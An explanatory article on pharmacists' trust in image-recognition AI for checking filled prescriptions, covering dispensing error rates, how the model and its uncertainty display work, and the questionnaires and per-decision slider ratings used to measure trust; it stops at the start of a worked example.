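# Pharmacists' trust in AI-assisted pill verification, and how trust is measured

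## How a filled prescription is checked, and what the AI adds

Pill verification is the final check on a filled prescription. A pharmacist compares the tablets or capsules in the bottle with a reference image of the prescribed drug and strength, then accepts or rejects the bottle. A bottle is called a right fill if it contains the right pills and a misfill if it contains the wrong ones. Image-recognition AI can make the same comparison from a photograph and advise the pharmacist. Software that advises health professionals on decisions about patients or medicines, as this AI does, is called clinical decision support.

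The AI's advice helps only if pharmacists follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers who test these aids therefore measure pharmacists' trust as well as the software's accuracy. Most of the direct evidence comes from one group at the University of Michigan, which built its own AI and had licensed pharmacists use it in a simulated verification task.

### From the prescription to the sealed bottle

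In a typical community pharmacy, a staff member takes a stock bottle from the shelf, scans its barcode and the one on the prescription label, counts pills into a vial and labels the vial. The pharmacist then verifies the contents. A mail-order pharmacy may automate most of this. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* (Lester, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a mail-order pharmacy where a robot counts the pills into a vial, labels it, photographs the contents from above and caps it. The pharmacy also weighs the contents, and staff get an alert if the weight falls outside set bounds. The pharmacist verifies the contents from the photograph.

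Most pharmacists still check a filled prescription by looking at the physical bottle, though the industry is moving towards pictures, according to *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025). As of 2021, 24 US states allowed pharmacists to do the check from another site (Lester and colleagues, 2021). Verifying and dispensing take 30 to 48% of a pharmacist's time. During the same check, the pharmacist may also look for drug interactions, confirm the pill count and read the directions on the label, none of which the AI in these experiments does.

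A barcode scan is good at catching the wrong stock bottle. If the codes on the bottle and the label don't match, the system alerts staff before anyone counts a pill. But the scan doesn't check what goes into the vial, so a technician can scan the correct bottle and then count from another one open beside it. Staff under pressure also find ways around scanning. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) note in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* that hospitals and pharmacies that adopted barcodes had fewer medication errors overall. But Lester and colleagues cite a 2015 hospital study in which scanning left the number of errors unchanged and shifted their type from wrong ingredient towards wrong strength and wrong quantity.

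Wrong-strength errors are hard to spot because two strengths of one drug can look nearly the same. A pill taken out of its packaging also loses its printed name and strength, a problem that *Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process* raises for hospital wards. Someone then has to check the pill by its colour, shape, imprint (the characters stamped into it) and score line (a groove for splitting the tablet). In an earlier simulated verification task cited by Lester and colleagues, unaided people caught between 88.2 and 94.2% of the misfills.

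### How often pharmacies make dispensing errors

American authors most often quote an error rate of 1.5% of prescriptions, which comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of community pharmacy error rates in the USA* (Campbell, Patel and colleagues, 2018). The review found eleven studies published from 1993 to 2015. Nine gave enough data to pool, and they produced the 1.5% rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 1.8%.

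That narrow interval is hard to trust because a single study supplied 1,420,091 of the 1,461,128 prescriptions in the pool. That study searched patient records only for mix-ups between drugs with similar names, and found 43 errors, or 0.003%. (The review prints 0.00003%, which is the proportion mislabeled as a percentage.) When Campbell and colleagues left that study out, the pooled rate rose to 2.5%.

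The method of detection made an even larger difference:

| How researchers found the errors | Pooled error rate |
|---|---|
| Secret shoppers presented prescriptions and inspected what they received | 37.1% |
| Observers watched the staff at work | 1.8% |
| Reviewers audited the records | 0.5% |
| Staff reported their own errors | 0.1% |

The secret-shopper rate comes from two studies of 100 prescriptions each, and in one of them every prescription required the pharmacist to counsel the patient. A second source of disagreement is what counts as an error. *Improving Public Health by Advancing a Multicomponent Approach* (2024), a policy statement of the American Public Health Association (APHA), includes failure to counsel, faulty label information and harmful drug interactions, as well as wrong drugs and strengths. Software that checks pills by appearance could catch only wrong drugs and strengths.

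Some studies also count errors that staff caught in time. In *The road to safer dispensing*, for instance, Alivio, Teoh and Mukadam set out to evaluate the errors that staff in an Australian hospital dispensary found at the final check. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Understanding dispensing errors and risk* separates such prevented errors from unprevented ones, in which the wrong medicine reaches the patient. Verification worked when an error was prevented, so a study that counts both kinds will report a higher error rate for the same pharmacy than one that counts only unprevented errors.

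Dispensing error rates also depend on the denominator. *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (Clough and Tan, 2024) pooled 62 studies from around the world, 44 of them in hospitals and 15 in the community, and found an error rate of 1.6% (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.1%), with individual estimates ranging from 0 to 33.3%. Forty-five of the studies divided the errors by dispensed items, seven by doses and five by patients. If a patient takes home ten medicines and one is wrong, the error rate is 10% by item and 100% by patient. In *Medication errors in community pharmacies*, another international review, 18 studies gave no denominator.

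The Michigan group's papers are inconsistent about the error rate. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) give 1.5% in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Tsai and colleagues give 2.4 errors per 100 prescriptions in community pharmacies and cite the review by Um, Clough and Tan, whose pooled rate for all settings is 1.6%. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) write in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* that rates can exceed 1%.

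The most useful error rate for pill verification may be 0.25%, from a multi-site study of community pharmacies cited by Lester and colleagues (2021). The study counted only wrong drugs, wrong strengths and wrong labels, and found 278 in 109,558 prescriptions. APHA applies the higher 1.5% rate to the roughly 4.5 billion prescriptions that US outpatient pharmacies dispensed in 2022 and gets 67.5 million errors. At 0.25% the total would be about 11 million, roughly a sixth as many, and would include label errors that an image of the pills would not reveal.

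### How the AI identifies the pills

The AI in the pharmacist experiments identifies the drug in the photograph. The software then compares that drug with the one on the prescription to check whether the bottle is correct.

The input is a photograph, taken from above, of a pile of overlapping pills in an open vial. A ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer neural network for recognising images, processes the photograph and outputs a probability for each drug product it was trained to recognise. The researchers identify products by their National Drug Codes, the numbers used for drug products in the United States. They keep the nine digits that specify the ingredient, strength, dosage form and manufacturer, and drop the digits for package size.

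An ordinary network gives the same probabilities each time it processes the same picture. This one includes random dropout: on every run, a layer of the network switches some of its connections on or off by chance, so the probabilities come out slightly different. The software runs each photograph through the network 50 times. If p₁(k) is the probability that the first run assigns to drug code k, and so on up to p₅₀(k), the average for that code is

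p̄(k) = [p₁(k) + p₂(k) + … + p₅₀(k)] / 50

and the code with the highest average becomes the prediction. If it matches the code on the prescription, the advice is to accept the bottle. If it does not, the advice is to reject.

The spread across the 50 runs measures uncertainty, which the average alone can hide. In a hypothetical example, a code averages a probability of 0.6 if every run gives it 0.6. It also averages 0.6 if half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.3, but then the result varies with which connections happen to be active.

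The software identifies the pill first and then compares it with the prescription, so its advice can be right even when its identification is wrong. If the bottle contains the wrong drug and the network identifies it as some third drug, the codes still differ and the software correctly advises rejection. The AI approves a misfill only when it misidentifies the pill as the prescribed drug. When the fill is correct, any misidentification leads to a false rejection.

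### What the 98.5% accuracy figure covers

The images came from one US mail-order pharmacy, where a robot took 432,974 photographs of filled vials over a year. They cover 352 drug codes, with between 3 and 12,105 images per code and a median of 540.

The group's papers report two different figures of about 98.5%. Lester and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier, smaller network, a ResNet-18, on 65,274 images of 345 codes. It misidentified 571 of them, for an accuracy of 99.1%. Their 98.5% is the macro-average precision. They calculated the share of images assigned to each code that really showed that drug, then averaged those shares so that a rare drug counts as much as a common one. The ResNet-34 in the pharmacist experiments has an overall accuracy of 98.46%, the share of all images it identified correctly.

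The earlier network mostly confused pills that look alike. Lester and colleagues set aside 35 unusable photographs and reviewed the remaining 536 mistakes by hand. In 360 of them, the predicted drug had the same colour and shape as the real one. In 101 it also had the same manufacturer and at least one imprint character in common, and these were usually two strengths of the same ingredient. For example, one manufacturer's 30 mg and 40 mg paroxetine tablets are both round and blue with an M on one side, and differ in size and in whether the other side reads N3 or N4. Some mistakes were less understandable, such as identifying amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, as the gout drug allopurinol in 21 of 31 photographs. In a set of 300 images that Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled for an experiment, 93% of the newer network's mistakes were between pills of the same colour and shape. Pharmacists are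 likely to struggle with many of the same pairs, so the AI is probably weakest where they would most want a second opinion.

All the images show tablets and capsules with one of 352 codes, so the accuracy figure doesn't apply to other pills or to liquids, creams, inhalers or injections. The network can only output codes it was trained on, so it will assign one of them to any other pill. All the 2021 images came from a single machine, and Lester and colleagues warn that performance may drop with different lighting, backgrounds or resolution. There is some evidence of this in their error analysis, in which 8.2% of the misidentified images had an unusual background, compared with 0.4% in a sample of correctly identified ones. A hospital, or a community pharmacy with a camera on the counter, would be a new setting for the network.

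The network correctly identifies the drug in a picture 98.5% of the time. The share of real misfills it would catch depends on which wrong pills end up in which bottles, and could be well below 98.5% if staff mostly confuse strengths that look alike.

Reported accuracies for other pill-recognition systems range from the high eighties to the high nineties in percent. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, a systematic review, warns against ranking these systems because their datasets differ so much in the number of images and drugs. Products that count pills by camera are also on the market.

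### What the pharmacist sees

The pharmacist's screen shows the reference image, the photograph of the filled vial and the prescription details. The AI adds one or two displays.

The check plot has four boxes, for imprint, colour, shape and score line. A box is green with a tick if the predicted drug matches the prescribed one on that feature, and has a red X if it does not. If all four boxes are green, the AI recommends accepting the bottle; otherwise, it recommends rejecting it. The group chose these features because pharmacists in its design sessions named them as the most important for the task. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested in 2024, a red box also shows the feature the AI predicted, such as the imprint, so that the pharmacist knows what to look for.

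The check plot doesn't show how close the AI's decision was, so some participants also had the uncertainty plot, a histogram of the 50 probabilities. A tall green peak means the runs agreed on a high probability, while a low, wide spread of several colours means they disagreed. The uncertainty plot's effect on trust depended on what the AI had just got right or wrong.

The histogram is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues (2025) define it as the probabilities for the *predicted* code, so a green peak next to a red X should mean that the AI has identified a different drug with high confidence. Tsai and colleagues describe the same histogram as the likelihood that the predicted code matches the *expected* one. The two descriptions are equivalent only when the AI advises accepting. When it advises rejecting, a pharmacist with the second description in mind could take a green peak as a sign that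 the bottle holds the right drug.

Each verification with the AI ends in one of four ways. The counts are the number of times each outcome occurred in the 100 AI-assisted trials of the group's first experiment.

| | AI advises accepting | AI advises rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Right fill** | Right advice; the bottle can go out (60 trials) | False alarm; the pharmacist rechecks a good bottle (16 trials) |
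| **Misfill** | Miss; the wrong pills may reach a patient (2 trials) | Right advice; the pharmacist can stop the error (22 trials) |

The researchers included far more AI errors than the network normally makes, because at 98.46% accuracy a pharmacist would see only one or two errors in 100 trials. Their papers give the resulting accuracy as 79% in some places and 82% in others. The difference comes from the two-step design. The AI's advice was right in 82 trials, but in three of those it rejected a misfill despite misidentifying the pill, which leaves 79 correct identifications.

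A false alarm takes time to check, and frequent false alarms add to workload and fatigue. If an error is missed, a patient who takes pills for anxiety can receive a blood-pressure drug instead. Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude that an aid for this task should lean towards false alarms rather than misses.

### Trust and reliance

Kim and colleagues define trust as the attitude that an aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, a definition they take from a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See on trust in automation. Both conditions apply to verification. A pharmacist with a long queue cannot be certain that every bottle is filled correctly, and she may be held responsible for an error. In the US, the average paid claim for a wrong drug or dose is close to $125,000. She trusts the check plot if she expects it to help her catch an incorrectly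 filled bottle.

Reliance is what the pharmacist does with the AI's advice. It often goes along with trust, but not always. A pharmacist may rate the AI highly and still study every imprint herself, or think little of it and click "accept" on four green boxes because the pharmacy closes in ten minutes. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, such as approving 40 mg paroxetine in a bottle labeled 30 mg because the check plot is green. Under-reliance means overruling correct advice, such as sending out that same bottle after the AI has flagged it.

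Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is in the case at hand. The 2021 network correctly identified all 186 test images of triangular tablets, so a pharmacist could reasonably rely on it for those, but should rely on it much less to tell apart two strengths of a round blue tablet. The probabilities it reports can help pharmacists calibrate their trust only if they are accurate. The 2021 network's were too low. When it gave a prediction a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, it was right 89% of the time, so a pharmacist who took the numbers literally would trust it too little. Lester and colleagues worry instead that people who find the AI is right more often than its probabilities suggest will come to rely on it too much. Both seem possible, perhaps in the same person at different times.

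Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both leave pharmacists' trust poorly calibrated. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over one's own expertise. For example, a pharmacist might read N4 on a tablet where the reference shows N3, but see four green boxes and decide that she must have misread it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to lose trust quickly and lastingly after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, even if it outperforms people. For example, after the AI rejects a bottle that is plainly correct, a pharmacist might ignore its red boxes for the rest of the shift, including the one on a real misfill.

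## Questionnaires on trust in machines in general and in one system

Researchers use questionnaires to measure two kinds of trust. Trust propensity is a person's general tendency to trust machines, and researchers ask about it before the person uses the machine under study. They ask about trust in a particular system after the person has used it or at least read a description of it. The two can differ a lot. For example, a pharmacist who is comfortable with scanners and pill counters may have a high trust propensity but report little trust in an AI that has rejected six correctly filled bottles in a row.

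Only trust in a particular system can be well or poorly calibrated, because a propensity score doesn't refer to a specific machine whose accuracy someone could check. Researchers can still use propensity to predict who will come to trust a new aid, as the Michigan group later did with 50 pharmacists, or to check whether two groups of participants had similar propensity at the start.

Kim and colleagues (2025) made such a check in their experiment on the uncertainty plot, which 15 pharmacists saw and 15 did not. They found no significant difference in propensity between the groups (p = 0.20), but with so few participants, this is weak evidence that the groups were alike. The reported effect size of 0.31 standard deviations amounts to five or six points out of 100, and the sign of the test statistic suggests that the group with the plot scored higher. Some of any later difference in trust could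 therefore have been there from the start.

### The six-item propensity scale

The Michigan group measured propensity to trust machines with a six-item scale that Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) used in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*. One item is "My tendency to trust machines is high". People rate how far they agree with each statement, and the researchers average the ratings. The response scale varies between studies. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) used seven options in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), while Kim and colleagues report a score out of 100.

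The usual evidence that such a scale is reliable is Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. For a scale with k items it is

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / V]

where v₁ to vₖ are the variances of the individual items and V is the variance of their sum. If the answers to different items are unrelated, V equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If each person gives every item the same rating, alpha is 1. McGrath and colleagues found an alpha of 0.90 among 270 US adults recruited online, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.6 between items.

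That is high, but alpha is calculated from answers given in a single sitting. Propensity is supposed to be a stable trait, and testing that requires asking the same people again some weeks later. Alpha can also be high because the items repeat each other in slightly different words. Kim and colleagues report no alpha for their 30 pharmacists, so this evidence comes from the general public. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) presents a newer scale, PTT-A. Its developers started from an online study of 669 people and examined the scale's quality in a second study.

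McGrath and colleagues also tested whether propensity to trust predicts trust in one system. After completing the six items, each participant read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing phone plans or a medical diagnosis app. Half read that the AI had performed well and half that it had performed badly. All then rated their trust in it. Among those who read that it had performed well, the correlation between propensity and trust was 0.67 for the car, 0.41 for the assistant and 0.53 for the medical app. Among those who read that it had performed badly, the correlations were 0.15, 0.13 and −0.09, none of them statistically significant.

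People's general tendency to trust machines seems to matter little once they have a reason to distrust the particular machine they are using. If pharmacists respond the same way, their propensity scores should predict their trust best while the AI has made few visible mistakes, and should be much less useful for predicting how they react to an AI that is often wrong.

### Converting a score from one scale to another

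The 30 pharmacists had a mean propensity of 72 out of 100, with a standard deviation (how widely the scores spread around the mean) of 18.08. To compare them with people in other studies, Kim and colleagues converted these figures to a mean of 5.03 and a standard deviation of 2.09 on a 7-point scale, but both converted figures appear to be wrong.

A scale from 1 to 7 has only six units between its ends. A score of 0 out of 100 has to become 1, and a score of 100 has to become 7, so the conversion for a score x is

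y = 1 + 6x / 100

This turns 72 into 5.32. Converting the standard deviation takes only the multiplication by 0.06, which gives 1.08, because adding 1 to every score doesn't change the distances between scores.

The published figures fit a different calculation, in which the mean is 0.07 times the original and the standard deviation is 0.06 times the original plus 1. Under that rule, a person who chose the lowest possible answer would get 0, which is not on a 1-to-7 scale. A person exactly in the middle would get 3.5 instead of 4. Kim and colleagues also convert the scores of three groups of young adults from a study by Yang and colleagues, and the same pattern appears there:

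| Group | Mean (SD) out of 100 | Published conversion | Conversion to a 1-to-7 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pharmacists | 72 (18.08) | 5.03 (2.09) | 5.32 (1.08) |
| Young adults, group 1 | 72.6 (14.8) | 5.08 (1.89) | 5.36 (0.89) |
| Young adults, group 2 | 69.4 (10.4) | 4.86 (1.62) | 5.16 (0.62) |
| Young adults, group 3 | 69.4 (14.4) | 4.86 (1.86) | 5.16 (0.86) |

The error in the mean is small, about 0.3 points. The error in the standard deviation is more misleading, because it makes pharmacists look almost twice as divided about machines as they are. A score one standard deviation above the published mean would be 7.12, which is above the scale's maximum.

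Kim and colleagues also compare the pharmacists with 69 college students studied by Merritt and colleagues, and report the students' mean as 3.56 (SD 0.6) on a 7-point scale. That would put the students below the midpoint of 4, while every other group in the comparison is close to 5. The students more likely answered on a 5-point scale, in which case their mean converts to 1 + 6 × (3.56 − 1) / 4 = 4.84 (SD 0.9) on a 7-point scale, in line with the other groups. The 3.56 is therefore poor evidence that pharmacists trust machines more than students do.

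The safest comparison is with Yang's young adults, because their scores were also out of 100. They scored 69.4 to 72.6, so the pharmacists' 72 is unremarkable. Converted to a seven-point scale, the pharmacists' score is 5.32, about half a point higher than the average of about 4.8 on the same six items among the 270 adults studied by McGrath and colleagues. That difference is uncertain because there were only 30 pharmacists (95% confidence interval about 4.9 to 5.7), they had volunteered for a study of an AI aid, and people may not use a 100-point range in the same way as seven fixed options. Pharmacists do seem to lean towards trusting machines, as Kim and colleagues conclude, but probably not much more than other people do.

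### Do pharmacists trust machines more as they gain experience?

Whitaker, Rowell, Kim and colleagues surveyed 99 licensed pharmacists for the *Journal of the American Pharmacists Association*. According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist Trust in AI Varies by Age and Training* (2026), the pharmacists generally leaned towards trusting automated technology. Age and work experience predicted higher scores, and those with more than 21 years' experience scored higher than younger colleagues.

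Drug Topics gives no mean scores, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The estimates are also imprecise because the sample was only 99. If scores varied as much as they did among the 30 pharmacists, and a quarter of the sample had more than 21 years' experience, a simple comparison of that quarter with the rest would have a margin of error of about eight points out of 100.

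Drug Topics offers exposure as the explanation. Experienced pharmacists have worked with successive generations of technology, from early barcode scanners to modern decision support, which may have made them more willing to trust the next one. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure and training might raise trust among younger pharmacists. That would work only if exposure is the cause, which a single survey can't establish.

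Researchers can't easily separate the effects of age, generation and experience on trust in a survey taken in one year. Everyone aged 60 was born at about the same time, so researchers can't tell whether people become more trusting as they age or whether that generation always was. Most 60-year-old pharmacists have also been in the profession for decades.

New and veteran pharmacists' average scores can also differ because some pharmacists leave. Suppose half of all new pharmacists score 60 and half score 80, and over twenty years everyone in the lower group moves to work with less automation. New pharmacists would average 70 and veterans 80, although nobody's trust had changed. The veterans who remain may be more likely to own or manage a pharmacy, and so to have chosen its machines themselves.

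The comparison with Yang's young adults gives some reason to doubt the exposure explanation. The young adults had a mean age of 23, while the 30 pharmacists had a mean age of 39 and just over half had worked for more than ten years. If years of using scanners and counters raised propensity to trust machines by much, the pharmacists should have scored clearly higher, and they didn't. People who go into pharmacy may start out less trusting than average and become more trusting with experience, but neither study can show that.

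Opinion surveys about AI don't consistently find more favorable views among experienced pharmacists either. In *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, a survey of 340 pharmacists, those with more than ten years' experience saw less benefit in AI than those with one to five years, but they also had fewer concerns. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into UAE Community Pharmacies*, the pharmacists who expected to use language models were slightly younger than the rest. *Attitudes, Willingness, and Barriers Among Hospital Pharmacists Toward Artificial Intelligence Integration* reports no significant link with age or experience, but only six of its 93 respondents were in the more willing group, too few to conclude much.

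These surveys don't directly contradict Whitaker's result, because a pharmacist can trust a barcode scanner and dislike chatbots. But they suggest that years in the job are a poor measure of exposure to AI. Among the 340 pharmacists, those who understood AI better were more positive about it, while those with the most experience were less positive.

To test the exposure explanation better, researchers would record which machines each pharmacist has used. They would also measure propensity to trust before and after a pharmacy installs a new machine, and compare the change with that in similar pharmacies that install nothing. Even if exposure did raise propensity, patients wouldn't necessarily be safer, because a young pharmacist with a lower score might be quicker to notice that the AI has approved the wrong pills.

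### The standard questionnaire about one system

McGrath and colleagues describe the Trust in Automation Scale as the most widely used questionnaire about trust in one system. It goes back to a US Air Force research report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and most researchers cite the journal article that followed in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". The researchers reverse the negative ratings and average all twelve:

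T = [(8 − x₁) + … + (8 − x₅) + x₆ + … + x₁₂] / 12

Some of the statements fit pill verification badly. The last one is "I am familiar with the system", and a pharmacist will agree with it more after 100 bottles than after one, whatever she thinks of the AI's advice. If her answer to that item rises from 1 to 7 and nothing else changes, her trust score rises by half a point. Being wary lowers the score, even though a pharmacist with well-calibrated trust should be wary of the AI's advice when different strengths of a drug look alike.

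Expert reviewers have also criticized how Jian and colleagues built the scale (*Trust in Automation*, HRI Scale Database, 2025). They note that the original studies tested single words, while the finished scale consists of full statements. Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. The reviewers also found no test of validity (whether a scale measures what it is meant to measure) in the original article.

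The scale may also bias people towards positive answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested for this bias in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* and found it. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weaker evidence of trust than it looks. The bias matters less when researchers compare two groups who completed the same version, because it should raise both groups' scores.

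McGrath and colleagues supplied some of the missing validation in a study of 270 adults. People who read that an AI had performed well gave it much higher trust scores than people who read that it had performed badly (averages of 4.66 and 2.66 for the medical app). Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the AI's recommendation, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, propensity to trust and the AI's described performance.

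Their results gave less support to a single trust score. Jian and colleagues had proposed that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, but the answers fell into two groups, roughly the positive and the negative statements, with "I am wary of the system" belonging partly to both. Averaging the two groups can hide a real difference between people. A pharmacist who answers 4 to everything scores 4.0, while one who answers 6 to everything because she finds the AI both dependable and suspicious scores 4.3. The two would probably treat a green check plot quite differently.

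The conditions of this validation were very different from those in a pharmacy. The participants were members of the public who read a few sentences about an AI and said what they would do. None of them used the AI or was responsible for a patient's safety. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) also set out to validate the scale for AI in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, because researchers often have to borrow trust questionnaires from other fields.

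Researchers also change the wording to suit their systems. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which is about this scale, warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Researchers who replace "the system" with "the check plot" and drop the item about deception have in effect made a new scale, and evidence about the original may not apply to it.

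### Single questions and scales written for one study

Many researchers write their own questions instead. McGrath and colleagues cite an earlier review that identified 30 scales for trust in technology and found that custom measures, often a single question, were the most common choice. A pharmacist can answer a single question in a couple of seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every decision, as the Michigan group did. Responding to twelve statements after every bottle would interrupt the task and might change how she does it. As a compromise, McGrath and colleagues also developed a three-item version of the Jian scale, and found that it predicted people's intentions in much the same way as the full one.

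*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) shows that the wording of custom questions varies widely. Some researchers asked "Do you trust the AI assistance?" Others asked clinicians to rate whether they trusted a prediction "enough to incorporate it into my decision-making", which is close to asking about reliance, so a pharmacist could say yes to the first question and no to the second.

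Another statement in that review is "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". Someone who trusts the system for a different reason has no good way to answer. To answer, people also need to know where their trust comes from, and Merritt and her co-authors concluded in 2013 that users may not be able to report this accurately.

Answers also depend on the situation people have in mind. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of 57 respondents said they trusted AI for stable patients on a ward, but only 44% said so for critically ill patients in intensive care. One general question would not have shown that difference. A pharmacist's trust in the check plot may also vary with the pill, and researchers who ask her only once, at the end of a session, can't tell which kind of pill she was thinking of.

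Researchers who write their own questions often check only face validity, meaning that the questions look sensible to the people who review them. For *Is accuracy enough?*, a survey about AI in clinical neurophysiology, the researchers and one patient representative wrote the items and kept those they judged to have high face validity. For *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, a study of autism screening, the researchers piloted their questions on two professionals and said this was not a formal validation. These checks may be enough for a first exploration, but they don't establish that a rating of 5 reflects more trust than a rating of 4, or that the same clinician would give the same answer a week later.

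### How rarely researchers use validated scales with clinicians

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies of health workers' trust in AI decision support. By their count, 19 of the studies (70%) used semistructured interviews and five used rating scales, one of them alongside yes-or-no questions. Of the other three, one used a focus group, one a design exercise, and one a protocol in which clinicians thought aloud.

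The count of 19 interview studies is probably too high, because Tun and colleagues classify two of them elsewhere in the review as quantitative surveys, one with 297 participants. If both used questionnaires, then seven of the 27 studies used them.

For the five rating-scale studies, the review gives little more than the type of scale or its range, such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 10. It doesn't name an established trust questionnaire, such as Jian's or Merritt's, for any of the 27 studies. Some studies may have used one that the review didn't record, but standard scales are unlikely to be common in this field. Only one study was about pharmacists alone, and it examined the views of 13 critical care pharmacists on AI for dosing the antibiotic vancomycin.

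*A systematic review of consumers' and healthcare professionals' trust in digital healthcare* (2025), which covers 49 studies, also concludes that researchers don't yet understand the components of trust well enough to build a sound standard measure. Research on robots has a similar problem. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% of the studies used custom questions and 20.6% used validated tools.

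Even a published scale can produce scores that are hard to interpret. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, used an eight-item trust scale and added up the answers, each scored from 1 to 5. It gives the possible range as 5 to 40, but the lowest possible total is 8. A reader who relied on the printed range would put the midpoint at 22.5 instead of 24, and would think a nurse who scored 23 was slightly trusting when she was slightly below neutral.

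Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) argue in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* that existing questionnaires measure only trust in technology in general and perceptions of whether a system deserves trust. Their scale is for members of the public who get health advice from AI. It would need fresh testing before use in pharmacies, because pharmacists checking pills have professional knowledge and a legal duty that those users lack.

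That testing should include what pharmacists do. *Beyond willingness* reports that pharmacists who trust AI decision support more are also more willing to use it, but both measures are self-reported. A person who tends to give favourable answers will give them to both sets of questions. For pill verification, a more useful test would check whether pharmacists with high trust scores approve more of the misfills the AI missed, and whether those with low scores reject more of the correct fills it approved.

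## Trust ratings taken after every decision

To track how trust changes during a session, researchers ask pharmacists to rate their trust in the AI after every decision. A questionnaire at the end of the session produces only one score, which can be the same for a pharmacist who trusted the AI moderately all along and one who trusted it almost completely until it approved the wrong pills in one of the last bottles.

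A final score may also depend too much on when things happened. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, argue that measuring trust only after people finish working with a robot hides changes along the way and gives extra weight to what happened first or last. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) reports that the order of good and bad performance affected trust, possibly because people gave recent events more weight. If pharmacists do the same, an AI error on bottle 98 would lower the final score more than an identical error on bottle 40.

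### How the slider works

After each decision in the Michigan experiments, the screen shows the pharmacist whether she was right. She then rates her trust in the AI by moving a slider between "Not at all trust" and "Completely trust". The software converts the slider's position to a number from 0 to 100.

X. Jessie Yang, a member of the group, had already used nearly the same procedure outside pharmacy in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). The study tested the 75 young adults whose propensity scores were so close to the pharmacists'. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then saw 40 pairs of pictures and had to pick the one they had seen before. For each pair, they made a first choice, saw a decision aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70,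 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group.

After the last pair, participants also completed the 12-item Jian scale and an eight-item questionnaire by Muir and Moray. All the averages below are out of 100:

| How often the aid was right | Last slider rating | Jian scale | Muir and Moray scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

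The slider and the questionnaires gave quite different results within minutes of each other. The average slider rating was 17 points higher in the 80% group than in the 70% group, but the average Jian score was less than four points higher. One possible reason is that several Jian items, such as whether the aid "has integrity", make little sense for software that recognises pictures. People who don't know how to answer may choose the middle of the scale, which would pull the score towards 50.

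Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the slider's single question may not capture every side of trust. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023) compared people's average post-trial trust ratings with their scores on Merritt's propensity scale and found a correlation of only 0.21. (The text describes the correlation as negative, but the printed figure is positive.) This correlation is too weak for researchers to use one measure in place of the other.

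### Five measures from one set of ratings

Momentary trust, T(i), is the rating after decision i. The other measures all come from these ratings. For a session of n decisions:

Trust change after decision i = T(i) − T(i − 1)

Average trust = [T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n)] / n

End trust = T(n)

The area under the trust curve is the area beneath a line that joins the ratings on a graph. A standard way to calculate it is to average each pair of neighbouring ratings and add up the results:

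Area = [T(1) + T(2)] / 2 + [T(2) + T(3)] / 2 + … + [T(n − 1) + T(n)] / 2

Dividing the area by n − 1 puts it back on the scale from 0 to 100. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that an averaged area captures trust over a whole session better than a rating taken after the experiment. The averaged area calculated above is almost the same as average trust, except that the first and last ratings count half as much as the others.

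Suppose a pharmacist checks ten bottles, and the AI's advice is right every time except on the eighth:

| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
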